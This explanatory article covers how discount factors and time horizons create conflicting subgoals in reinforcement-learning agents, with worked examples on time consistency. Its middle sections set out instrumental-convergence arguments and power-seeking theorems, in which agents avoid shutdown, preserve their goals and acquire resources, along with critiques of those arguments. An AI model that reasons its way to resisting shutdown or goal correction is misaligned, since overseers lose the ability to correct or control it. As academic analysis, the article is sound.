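# How goals with different time horizons generate conflicting subgoals in AI agents

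## Goals, subgoals and time horizons

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and takes a series of actions to achieve a goal. Many agents have several goals, some of which may extend further into the future than others. A warehouse robot, for example, may have to ship today's orders and also make its battery last for years. Such an agent can face conflicting next steps even when a single plan would achieve all its goals, because the best next step for one goal can delay or rule out the best next step for another. Researchers study this problem mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. Some of the mathematics comes from economists' work on how people weigh the present against the future.

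A goal is something the agent values for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is an aim the agent pursues only because it helps to reach a goal. For example, the robot drives to the loading bay only because the parcels are there. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction between terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, and instrumental goals, which are valued for what they achieve.

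Much of the writing on instrumental subgoals is about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals might pursue the same things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes Leonard Dung's version, on which certain goals are "instrumentally useful for a wide range of final goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a formal definition, using an agent that has a randomly drawn utility function (its scoring of outcomes) and chooses between two actions. A ranking of the resulting situations is a weakly convergent instrumental goal if, whatever distribution the utility function is drawn from, the agent is at least as likely to choose the action with the higher-ranked result. Conflicts between time horizons arise instead within a single agent, when its several goals call for different first steps.

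### Rewards, policies and discounting

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect what happens next. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history.

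A designer can specify a goal in this model as a reward that the agent collects or as a condition that the world must meet. A condition can also be expressed as a reward. In the goal-conditioned processes that Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

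G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this gives the standard solution methods their strong convergence guarantees.

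For an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, the usual measure of how far ahead it looks is 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of the weights it gives to rewards at successive steps, 1 + γ + γ² + … If the agent earns one point at every step forever, its return is 1/(1−γ), the same as it would earn in 1/(1−γ) steps without discounting.

| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | First steps that hold at least half the total weight |
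|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 69 |

The last column follows Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). Hutter calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps by which half the total discount weight has accumulated. For γ = 0.95, the quasi-horizon is 20 steps and the effective horizon is 14, and Hutter says such an agent will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

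A reward beyond an agent's horizon can still affect its choices if it is large enough. An agent with γ = 0.9 will pass up 10 points now for 1,000 points 40 steps away, because the later reward is worth almost 15 points after discounting. The horizon is also measured in steps, which can be any length of time. Murphy notes that γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second. For an agent that acts once a day, it gives nearly three weeks.

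### Three ways to set a horizon

It is hard to avoid placing some limit on how much the future counts. Hutter describes an agent that can claim a single reward at any time, where the reward grows towards 1 the longer the agent waits. If the agent has a known lifespan, it should claim the reward at the last moment. If it lives for ever and gives all times equal weight, waiting one more step is always better, so it never claims the reward.

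*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the common remedies by how much weight an agent at the present step gives to a reward at some future step.

Under a fixed deadline, an agent counts rewards in full up to a certain date and ignores any that come later. Its best action can therefore depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for one point, but after jumping it is trapped and loses a point at every later step. The best strategy is to stay until the final step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the time remaining cannot learn this strategy, and the best it can do is stay in the first state for the whole game. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the state must include the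 time remaining.

An agent with a moving look-ahead window gives full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps from the present, and no weight to later rewards until they enter the window. Engineers call this method receding-horizon control. The agent plans to a fixed depth, takes the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Chess programs often work this way because it keeps the number of positions to search manageable. However, the agent may abandon its own plan when new rewards enter the window. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this cannot happen with a fixed deadline or a single constant discount factor.

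A discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of future rewards by the same proportion with every step, with no cutoff. Lattimore and Hutter mention a natural interpretation, in which the agent behaves as if it had a 1−γ chance of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards. The designer doesn't have to choose a final date, but the choice of γ is no less arbitrary, since, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts it, "every damping introduces a time scale."

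### The time horizon of a model's abilities

People who measure AI progress also use "time horizon" to describe the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes ongoing measurements of this kind in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for each model relating its chance of success to the time human experts need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In May 2026 METR added a note that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

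A capability horizon describes the difficulty of tasks. METR warns against reading it as the length of time a model can act on its own, and models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The difficulty scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

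A goal's horizon determines which future rewards count, and it is separate from a model's capability horizon. A model with a capability horizon of ten hours may have an objective that covers only its next reply. A very simple program can have a discount factor of 0.9999, and so a horizon of 10,000 steps, yet be unable to finish anything difficult. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also distinguishes both horizons from the number of actions a task requires, which is a property of the task regardless of which system attempts it.

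### The parcel and the battery

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel by the end of step 4 and recharge its battery by the end of step 6. Delivery takes four steps of work and recharging takes two. Recharging is usually a means to another end, but here the designer rewards it directly, so it counts as a goal. For the first step, the delivery goal produces the instrumental subgoal of heading for the customer's address, while the recharging goal produces the instrumental subgoal of heading for the charging dock.

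| What the robot does first | Parcel delivered | Battery recharged | Chance of recharging if 1% of steps end in breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | step 4, on time | step 6, on time | 94.1% |
| Recharge | step 6, two steps late | step 2, on time | 98.0% |

If the robot delivers the parcel first, it meets both deadlines with no time to spare. If it recharges first, the parcel is late. Splitting the work does not help, since even one step at the dock before the delivery delays the parcel to step 5. Goals are jointly satisfiable if at least one plan meets them all, so these two are jointly satisfiable as long as the robot does not break down.

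A planner that serves only the recharging goal and ignores the parcel has no reason to rush if it only has to meet the deadline, because it can start as late as the beginning of step 5 and still finish on time. With a 1% risk of breakdown per step, the planner goes to the dock at once, because the robot completes an immediate recharge with probability 0.99², or 98.0%, and a recharge after the delivery with probability 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. A planner that serves only the delivery has to set off with the parcel at once, since it has no slack. This is a subgoal conflict, because the best next step for one goal rules out or delays the best next step for the other. The conflict arises only when the breakdown risk is added to the deadlines. That risk has the same effect on the planner as a discount factor of 0.99.

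A planner that accounts for both goals can still choose the wrong order if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose it earns one point for each task finished on time. If it looks four steps ahead, delivering first and recharging first each earn one point, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it looks six steps ahead, one order earns two points and the other earns one.

In cases like this, the correct order removes the conflict by letting the agent meet both goals. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes another case, in which an agent can collect both a small reward nearby and a large one far away. If the large reward stays where it is, the efficient choice is to pick up the small one on the way. If the large reward disappears after a time limit, the agent has to fetch it first and come back for the small one, even though neither reward's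 value has changed.

Ordering the tasks cannot settle how much a delay matters. Delivering first lowers the recharging goal's chance of success by about four percentage points, and no schedule gives each goal the outcome that would be best for it alone, so the agent needs a rule for weighing one goal against the other. If it simply adds up the two discounted rewards, with γ = 0.99 for both and no reward for a late parcel, the recharging reward must be about 25 times as large as the delivery reward before recharging first comes out ahead. If the discount factor for recharging is lowered to 0.5 and the one for delivery stays the same, a reward about four times as large is enough. The agent may then drop the plan that meets both deadlines, even though the tasks, the deadlines and the plan itself have not changed. Better scheduling will not prevent this, because the conflict now comes from how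 the agent discounts each goal's reward over time. Unequal discount factors can also cause a preference reversal, in which the ranking of two outcomes flips merely because time has passed. The agent then lacks time consistency, meaning that a plan it judges best today may no longer look best when the later steps arrive.

Theorems about discounting describe what an ideal agent would do in any environment that meets their assumptions. Simulations show how particular learning algorithms behave in small worlds where the experimenter wrote the rewards. Tests of language models are closer to the systems people use, but a goal in a prompt does not specify a discount factor, so researchers can observe behaviour that looks like a conflict between time horizons without learning what caused it.

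## How the horizon decides which subgoal comes first

An agent with only one source of reward can have opposite subgoals depending on how far ahead it looks. Take a farm robot that earns points for grain. It can harvest, which pays 1 point at every step, or it can invest in an irrigation channel, which pays nothing for three steps and then 2 points at every step. If both go on forever, the returns are:

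Harvest: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

Invest: 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + … = 2γ³/(1−γ)

Investing is better when 2γ³ is greater than 1. That means γ³ must exceed 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.794.

| Discount factor γ | Return from harvesting | Return from investing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Harvest |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Harvest |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Invest |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 34.3 | Invest |

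The robot's first subgoal is to reach the ripe rows when γ = 0.5 and to fetch a spade when γ = 0.95. The reward is grain in both cases, and the facts about the field are the same.

If the robot harvests for n steps and then invests, its return is a weighted average of the two returns above, with weight 1−γⁿ on harvesting and γⁿ on investing. This average can't exceed the higher of the two returns, so the robot should either start investing now or never invest.

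The threshold depends on the size and delay of the payoff. If investing multiplies the reward per step by k after a delay of d steps, it is better when kγᵈ > 1. A tenfold gain after three steps is worth the wait even at γ = 0.5, while a 10% gain after the same delay requires a γ above 0.969. A look-ahead window of H steps produces the same kind of switch. The robot gets H points from harvesting and 2(H−3) from investing, so it invests only if it looks more than six steps ahead.

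### Patience and Blackwell optimality

Once γ is above 0.794, making the robot more patient no longer changes its choice. Researchers call a policy Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962.

Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold value of the discount factor γ above which the ranking of its deterministic stationary policies is fixed. Such a policy always picks the same action in a given state, so there are only finitely many of them. The return of each policy follows a smooth curve as γ varies, and two different curves of this kind cross only finitely many times, so the ranking cannot change above the last crossing. The curves for harvesting and investing cross once, at γ = 0.794.

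*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) proves a version of this for any finite set of policies and gives an example of what goes wrong below the threshold. In the example, a careful policy always reaches its goal in three or four steps, while a hasty one takes only two steps but succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.8 and the careful policy is equally likely to take three or four steps, the hasty policy has the higher return unless γ is above about 0.86.

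The same trade-off arises when a language model works through a problem before answering. Ayoub and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning before it. They prove that, when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one that reaches a correct answer soonest among those most likely to reach one. In their experiments, models trained with the discount gave substantially shorter responses than models trained without it and were just as accurate.

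Blackwell's result removes conflict only between goals that share a reward. If an agent values grain with γ = 0.95 for one purpose and γ = 0.99 for another, and both factors are above the threshold, the same policies are best for both. But if one goal rewards growing grain and the other rewards leaving the field as meadow, each has its own threshold and its own best policy, and raising the discount factors will not make those policies agree. The result also doesn't cover an agent that adds up goals with different discount factors, because the sum has no single γ to raise.

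Even when agents share a reward, how patient they need to be is hard to know in advance. An investment that raises income by 0.1% after three steps is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.9997, so agents with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 would disagree about whether to make it. In an infinite problem, there may be no such threshold. For example, Hutter's agent can claim a single reward that grows for as long as it waits, and the best time to claim it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

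### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Different rewards can still lead to the same subgoal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 set out the main argument for it. An agent that is switched off can't grow grain or prove theorems, so agents with either goal have a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a shared set of subgoals, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

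In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates two claims in this argument. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents can have several goals. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

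The two claims also differ in horizon. The subgoals on Bostrom's list usually require a sacrifice now for a later benefit, as the irrigation channel does. Suppose an agent can give up c points now to stay in operation and then earn 1 point at every later step, while an agent that is switched off earns nothing. An agent with discount factor γ gains by staying on if γ/(1−γ) > c. If c is 9, γ must be above 0.9, and if c is 99, γ must be above 0.99. An agent that cares only about the present step won't give up any points.

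*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into theorems. In its main example, an agent chooses among three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other two lead to a left-hand room and a right-hand room that the agent can't leave. Past the entrance, each room has two spots that the agent can move between. The agent can stay as long as it likes at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room.

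The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards in the left-hand room with those at the matching places in the right-hand room makes going right strictly better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but the reverse is not true, because the right-hand room offers an extra option. Optimal policies "tend" to keep options open in the sense that, among all the rearrangements of any given reward function, going right is optimal at least as often as going left.

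Turner and colleagues also give a formula for the power an agent has in a state s:

Power(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the return the agent would get from that state by acting optimally, R(s) is the reward for the state itself, and the average is over a range of possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

The discount factor affects these results in several ways:

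- At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the reward in the next state. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to go left as right, and by the same reasoning it is as likely to choose shutdown as either room. The tendency to keep options open disappears.
- At intermediate values, a longer horizon can reveal differences in power. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and a spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, whatever the value of γ. The spot in the left-hand room where the agent can stay also has a power of almost 2/3 when γ is near 0, because it too offers two choices for the next step. As γ approaches 1, its power falls to 7/12, because the agent can use the other spot only every second step.
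- The theorem that holds for every γ requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable theorem is for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case of γ = 1. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, including a version of the game Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards.

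Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that when γ is close to but below 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that which action gains the most power in a given state can depend on γ. Short-sighted optimal policies might gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal ones might gather lasting power.

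Thorstad's main objection is that counting reward functions reveals little about any particular agent. An agent that values shutdown most will choose shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that optimal policies tend to lead there, so designers could make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

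The objection is a good reason not to use the theorem to forecast what AI systems will do. Turner and colleagues note that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and they describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. But the theorem shows that the value of keeping options open can come from the structure of the environment, without any built-in desire for power.

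### Spending, committing and acting too soon

The comparison between harvesting and investing also covers three common conflicts between short and long horizons.

An agent with savings can spend them now or let them grow. If they grow by 5% per step and each unit spent gives the same reward before discounting, saving for one more step is better when 1.05γ > 1, where γ is the discount factor. Without a deadline, an agent patient enough to save never spends anything, just as Hutter's agent never claims its reward.

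An agent may also have to choose between committing now and keeping its options open. Suppose it can enter one of two rooms but can't leave afterwards. One room gives 1 point per step and the other gives nothing, and in three steps the agent will find out which is which. If it enters a room at random now, it earns half a point per step on average. If it waits, it earns a full point per step, starting three steps later.

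Finally, an agent can act on its best guess or gather information first. If its guess earns a point 60% of the time at each step, and two steps of testing would raise that to 90%, testing is worthwhile when 0.9γ² > 0.6. This assumes the agent learns nothing from acting.

| Short-horizon subgoal | Long-horizon subgoal | Condition for the long-horizon subgoal | γ must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | Save | 1.05γ > 1 | 0.952 |
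| Commit | Keep options open | γ³ > 1/2 | 0.794 |
| Act | Gather information | γ² > 2/3 | 0.816 |

An agent has conflicting subgoals when one of its goals has a time horizon below a threshold and another has a horizon above it. For example, a robot might have time to gather a little grain by tonight and finish a channel by the end of the month, but each goal on its own calls for a different first step.

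A longer horizon sometimes favours immediate commitment over caution. If the robot can dig the channel only today, a long horizon favours digging it now, while a short one favours continuing to harvest.

### When a means becomes an end

A designer might try to help a short-sighted agent by rewarding a useful subgoal directly, for example by giving the farm robot a reward for digging. This often speeds up learning, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows, using an environment with three states, that it can also do great harm.

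The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving, and the worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there.

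Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and yields 99 points, or almost 1 point per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this mistaken reward, staying there yields 5 points per step, while the full cycle yields only about 1. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the true reward. Any mistaken reward above about 1 point would have the same effect.

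More patience makes this problem worse. Marklund and colleagues study agents that maximise average reward, but we can also work through their example with a discount factor, γ. With the mistaken reward of 5, an agent whose γ is below about 0.96 moves on to the terminal goal, because it values 100 points at the next step more than repeated rewards of 5. A more patient agent stays where it is to keep collecting the smaller reward.

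Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing reward with value, where a state's value reflects the rewards an optimal agent can expect from there on. An agent can safely use correct values to choose its next step, but if it collects them as rewards, it can be rewarded for the same expected future again and again without ever reaching it. Their main theorem shows that even a slight mixture leads to the worst policy in this environment when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

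The mistake can also arise when a system learns its reward function from human choices. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, so a learning method that assumes they choose it for its immediate reward can treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps by what they will lead to, a standard method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

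An environment is vulnerable if its high-reward states are hard to revisit and it also has easily revisited states that are useful for reaching reward but provide little themselves. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on it with a learned reward function, and the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it is rewarded for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, it could earn more by repeating that exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient. The theorem applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. The game shows that similar behavior can occur even when that definition isn't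 met.

### Must an agent keep its goals?

Goal preservation is the most disputed item on Bostrom's list. The usual argument is that an agent which changes its goal will stop working towards the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that this is a mistake. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means only to the goals it has, so an agent that abandons a goal and stops pursuing it doesn't violate that requirement. On this view, keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but giving it up isn't irrational.

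One reply is that the irrational step comes earlier. Suppose the farm robot can press a button that erases its interest in grain. When it decides whether to press, it still wants grain and knows that pressing will leave the field unharvested. If it presses, it fails to do something necessary for a goal it still has. The paper answers that goals are a special case, because the robot no longer wants the grain by the time it fails to appear, and so never fails at a goal while holding it.

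Who is right depends on how the agent judges the future. If it scores all later steps by its present goal, it loses all the future grain by pressing the button, and it will make sacrifices to keep its goal for the same reason it will make them to stay in operation. If it scores each step by whatever goal it will have then, it does best by switching to a trivially easy goal. If it cares only about avoiding failure at goals it holds at the time, it loses nothing by abandoning a goal. The timing argument fits this last kind of agent.

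The standard model of reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward function for all future steps, so the timing argument gives no reason to expect such an agent to give up its goal freely. The timing argument does expose a hidden premise that an agent uses its present goal to judge times when it may no longer have that goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory and finds that instrumental rationality gives even an agent with random desires some bias towards preserving them.

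An agent that cares only about the present step has no reason to protect its goal for the next one, regardless of how it would score later steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models keep their goals over a long task.

### Conflicts that require look-ahead

An agent can settle some conflicts by looking only at its present situation. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot control method called AICON that works this way. At each moment, it estimates the state of the world, calculates which small movement would advance its goal fastest, and makes that movement, without searching through possible futures.

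This is enough to put many subgoals in the right order without anyone programming the sequence. When the task is to place a cube in a closed drawer, moving the cube can't help yet, so the robot opens the drawer first. Then it grasps the cube and carries it over. If the cube slips, grasping it becomes the most useful action again, and the robot goes back for it.

AICON can also handle goals that conflict at the same moment. If an obstacle stands between the robot and the cube, one goal pulls the hand forward and the other pulls it back. AICON gives priority to the stronger pull and follows the weaker one only in directions that don't work against it. If the two are directly opposed, the robot moves along the edge of the obstacle until a path opens. For this to work, AICON must resolve the conflict at the first quantity that both goals affect, such as the position of the hand. In a pushing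 task with a real robot, success fell from 98% to 12% when the method resolved conflicts only in joint movements.

A purely reactive agent can also waste time switching between two subgoals that are almost equally attractive. Small measurement errors can keep changing which one comes first, so the agent makes little progress on either. Mengers and colleagues say the usual remedy is to switch only when the new subgoal is better by a clear margin.

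AICON can't resolve a conflict that appears only through a sequence of future states. For example, it can't solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This is because some necessary moves seem to lead away from the solution, and nothing in the present state shows that they are needed. AICON also can't tell when an action now will rule out one that it will need later.

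The farm robot has the same difficulty, since digging brings no reward for three steps and harvesting brings one immediately. The delivery robot has it too, because its parcel would be late if it always did the quickest task first. Both robots have to predict the later results of each choice to see which is better.

Planning further ahead takes more computation, and errors in the robot's predictions build up with each step. Mengers and colleagues describe a compromise in which a reinforcement-learning policy chooses among the movements that AICON suggests. During training, the policy can learn when a less direct route leads to a better result later, so the robot doesn't have to plan ahead each time it acts. They have used this for navigation with several robots and for two-armed tasks. The policy's long-term choices still depend on its training, though, and may be wrong if conditions change.

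## Agents that change their plans as time passes

An agent with a single goal can abandon its own plan even when nothing unexpected happens. People do this too. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The sums and the dates are the same both times. This is a preference reversal, and economists often explain it by hyperbolic discounting, a rule that gives a reward t steps away the weight

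1/(1 + κt)

where κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets how steeply the weights fall at first. With κ = 0.2 and steps of one day, the two sums of money compare as follows:

| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110, a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $14.3 | $15.3 | $110 |
| 10 | $33.3 | $34.4 | $110 |
| 5 | $50.0 | $50.0 | Neither |
| 0 | $100.0 | $91.7 | $100 |

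For the agent whose discount rate falls with delay, the first day of waiting lowers a reward's value by 17%, but the thirty-first lowers it by less than 3%. An agent with a constant discount factor γ waits for $110 instead of taking $100 a day earlier if γ is above 0.909 per day, whether the money is a day away or a year away.

### The test for time consistency

Economists often describe an agent at successive moments as a series of "selves", each with its own view of the future. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The agent's discounting is time consistent if, in every possible environment, the plans that are best by its original weights are also best by its later weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each later step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

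d(k, t) = αₖ × d(0, t) for every step t from k onwards.

In words, the later weights must be the original weights all multiplied by the same number.

If an agent's weights change only by rescaling, its best plan stays the same. Multiplying every weight by 3, for example, multiplies the value of every plan by 3.

To show that nothing else will do, we have to find a choice on which the agent changes its mind whenever the later weights are not a rescaling. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give a short argument:

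1. If the later weights are not a rescaling, there are two future steps whose relative weight has changed. Call the earlier one t₁ and the later one t₂. The ratio of the weight on t₂ to the weight on t₁ was one number at the start and is a different number at step k.
2. Pick a number r between those two ratios.
3. Offer the agent a choice between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. It prefers the early reward if r is above its current ratio and the late one if r is below.
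4. Since r is above one ratio and below the other, the agent plans one thing at the start and prefers the opposite at step k.

The ratios are undefined if a weight is zero. But if one self gives a step no weight and another gives it some, their preferences still differ, because only the first is indifferent between a reward at that step and no reward.

The dollar example works the same way. With κ = 0.2, the ratio of the day 31 weight to the day 30 weight is 0.972 at the start and 0.833 when day 30 arrives. The ratio of $100 to $110 is 0.909, which lies between them, so the agent prefers the $110 at the start but switches to the $100 on day 30.

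### Why only exponential discounting works for delays

The economist Robert Strotz had already settled a special case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each moment by how far away it is. He showed that this person will keep to the original plan in general only if the weights fall exponentially, meaning by a constant factor γ per step.

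In discrete steps, the result follows from Lattimore and Hutter's test in a few lines. Let f(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. At the start, a reward at step t has the weight f(t). One step later it is only t−1 steps away, so its weight is f(t−1). Consistency requires the new weights to be a rescaling of the old ones:

f(t−1) = α × f(t) for every t from 1 onwards.

If γ = 1/α, then f(t) = γf(t−1), so f(1) = γf(0), f(2) = γ²f(0), and in general f(t) = γᵗf(0). Exponential weights also pass the test, because after k steps they have all been divided by γᵏ.

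Strotz's intuition was that a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 should give the two years the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957. Otherwise, the person will choose a different division when 1957 arrives. Exponential discounting meets this condition, but the sum of two exponential discount curves with different factors is not exponential, so an agent that adds up goals discounted at different rates can change its plans as time passes.

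Strotz's theorem covers only rules that weight a reward by its delay. An agent can also weight a reward by its date. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If Strotz values it highly because that day is a birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, whereas a weight based on delay would change. Any fixed list of weights for dates, even an irregular one, is time consistent because the agent keeps using the same list.

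| Rule | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | Based on | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | Delay | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | Delay | No |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if t−k is less than H, otherwise 0 | Delay | No |
| Fixed deadline m | 1 if t is before m, otherwise 0 | Date | Yes |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1, counting steps from 1 | Date | Yes |

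A fixed deadline and a moving window of the same length cover the same steps on the first day. With a moving window, though, the agent starts giving weight to a new future step each time it moves forward.

An agent that uses power discounting can become more patient and still be consistent. Its horizon grows roughly in proportion to its age, so it may make an investment when old that it would have refused when young. It never breaks a plan, though, because when young it already weighs distant dates against each other the same way it will when old.

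Exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans consistent only if the discount factor stays the same over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount exponentially at every step but with a factor that changes from one step to the next. Such an agent has a different objective at each step, even though any one of these objectives would produce consistent plans if the agent kept it.

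### Hyperbolic weights and unknown risks

Hyperbolic discounting can be a sensible response to uncertainty. As the first section explained, a constant risk of losing everything has the same effect as a constant discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) consider an agent that faces a constant risk but doesn't know how large it is. If the agent's beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution, a common distribution over positive numbers, the expected chance that a reward is still available after t steps falls hyperbolically.

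This does not by itself justify a preference reversal. An agent that has survived 30 days has learned that the risk is probably low. In the dollar example, its expected risk falls from 0.2 per day to about 0.03. It should therefore divide its original weights by the chance of having survived so far, which rescales them all by the same factor. On day 30 it values the next day's $110 at $106.9 and keeps waiting. An agent that takes the $100 instead is discounting from the start of the curve again, as if it had learned nothing from surviving.

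The agent that updates its beliefs can still look inconsistent to an observer. When it can choose between $100 now and $110 a day later, it takes the $100 on day 0 but waits for the $110 on day 30. It hasn't broken a plan, because the two choices are about different dates.

### A reward that the agent never collects

An agent whose plans are inconsistent over time can end up with no reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's main example, the agent chooses at each step whether to collect a reward, which it can do only once, or to wait and receive nothing for that step. The reward starts at 1/2 and rises with each step to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on towards 1.

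Suppose the agent uses a moving window of two steps, the present one and the next. At the start it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and plans to wait once and then collect. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent receives nothing, even though at each step it planned to collect at the next one.

The agent with γ = 0.9 multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every postponement:

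| Postponements | Reward | Value at the start | Value after one postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | No longer available |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.6075 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 | 0.648 |

The agent plans to postpone twice. After the first postponement, all the remaining values are larger by the same factor, so their order is unchanged and the agent collects 3/4 as planned.

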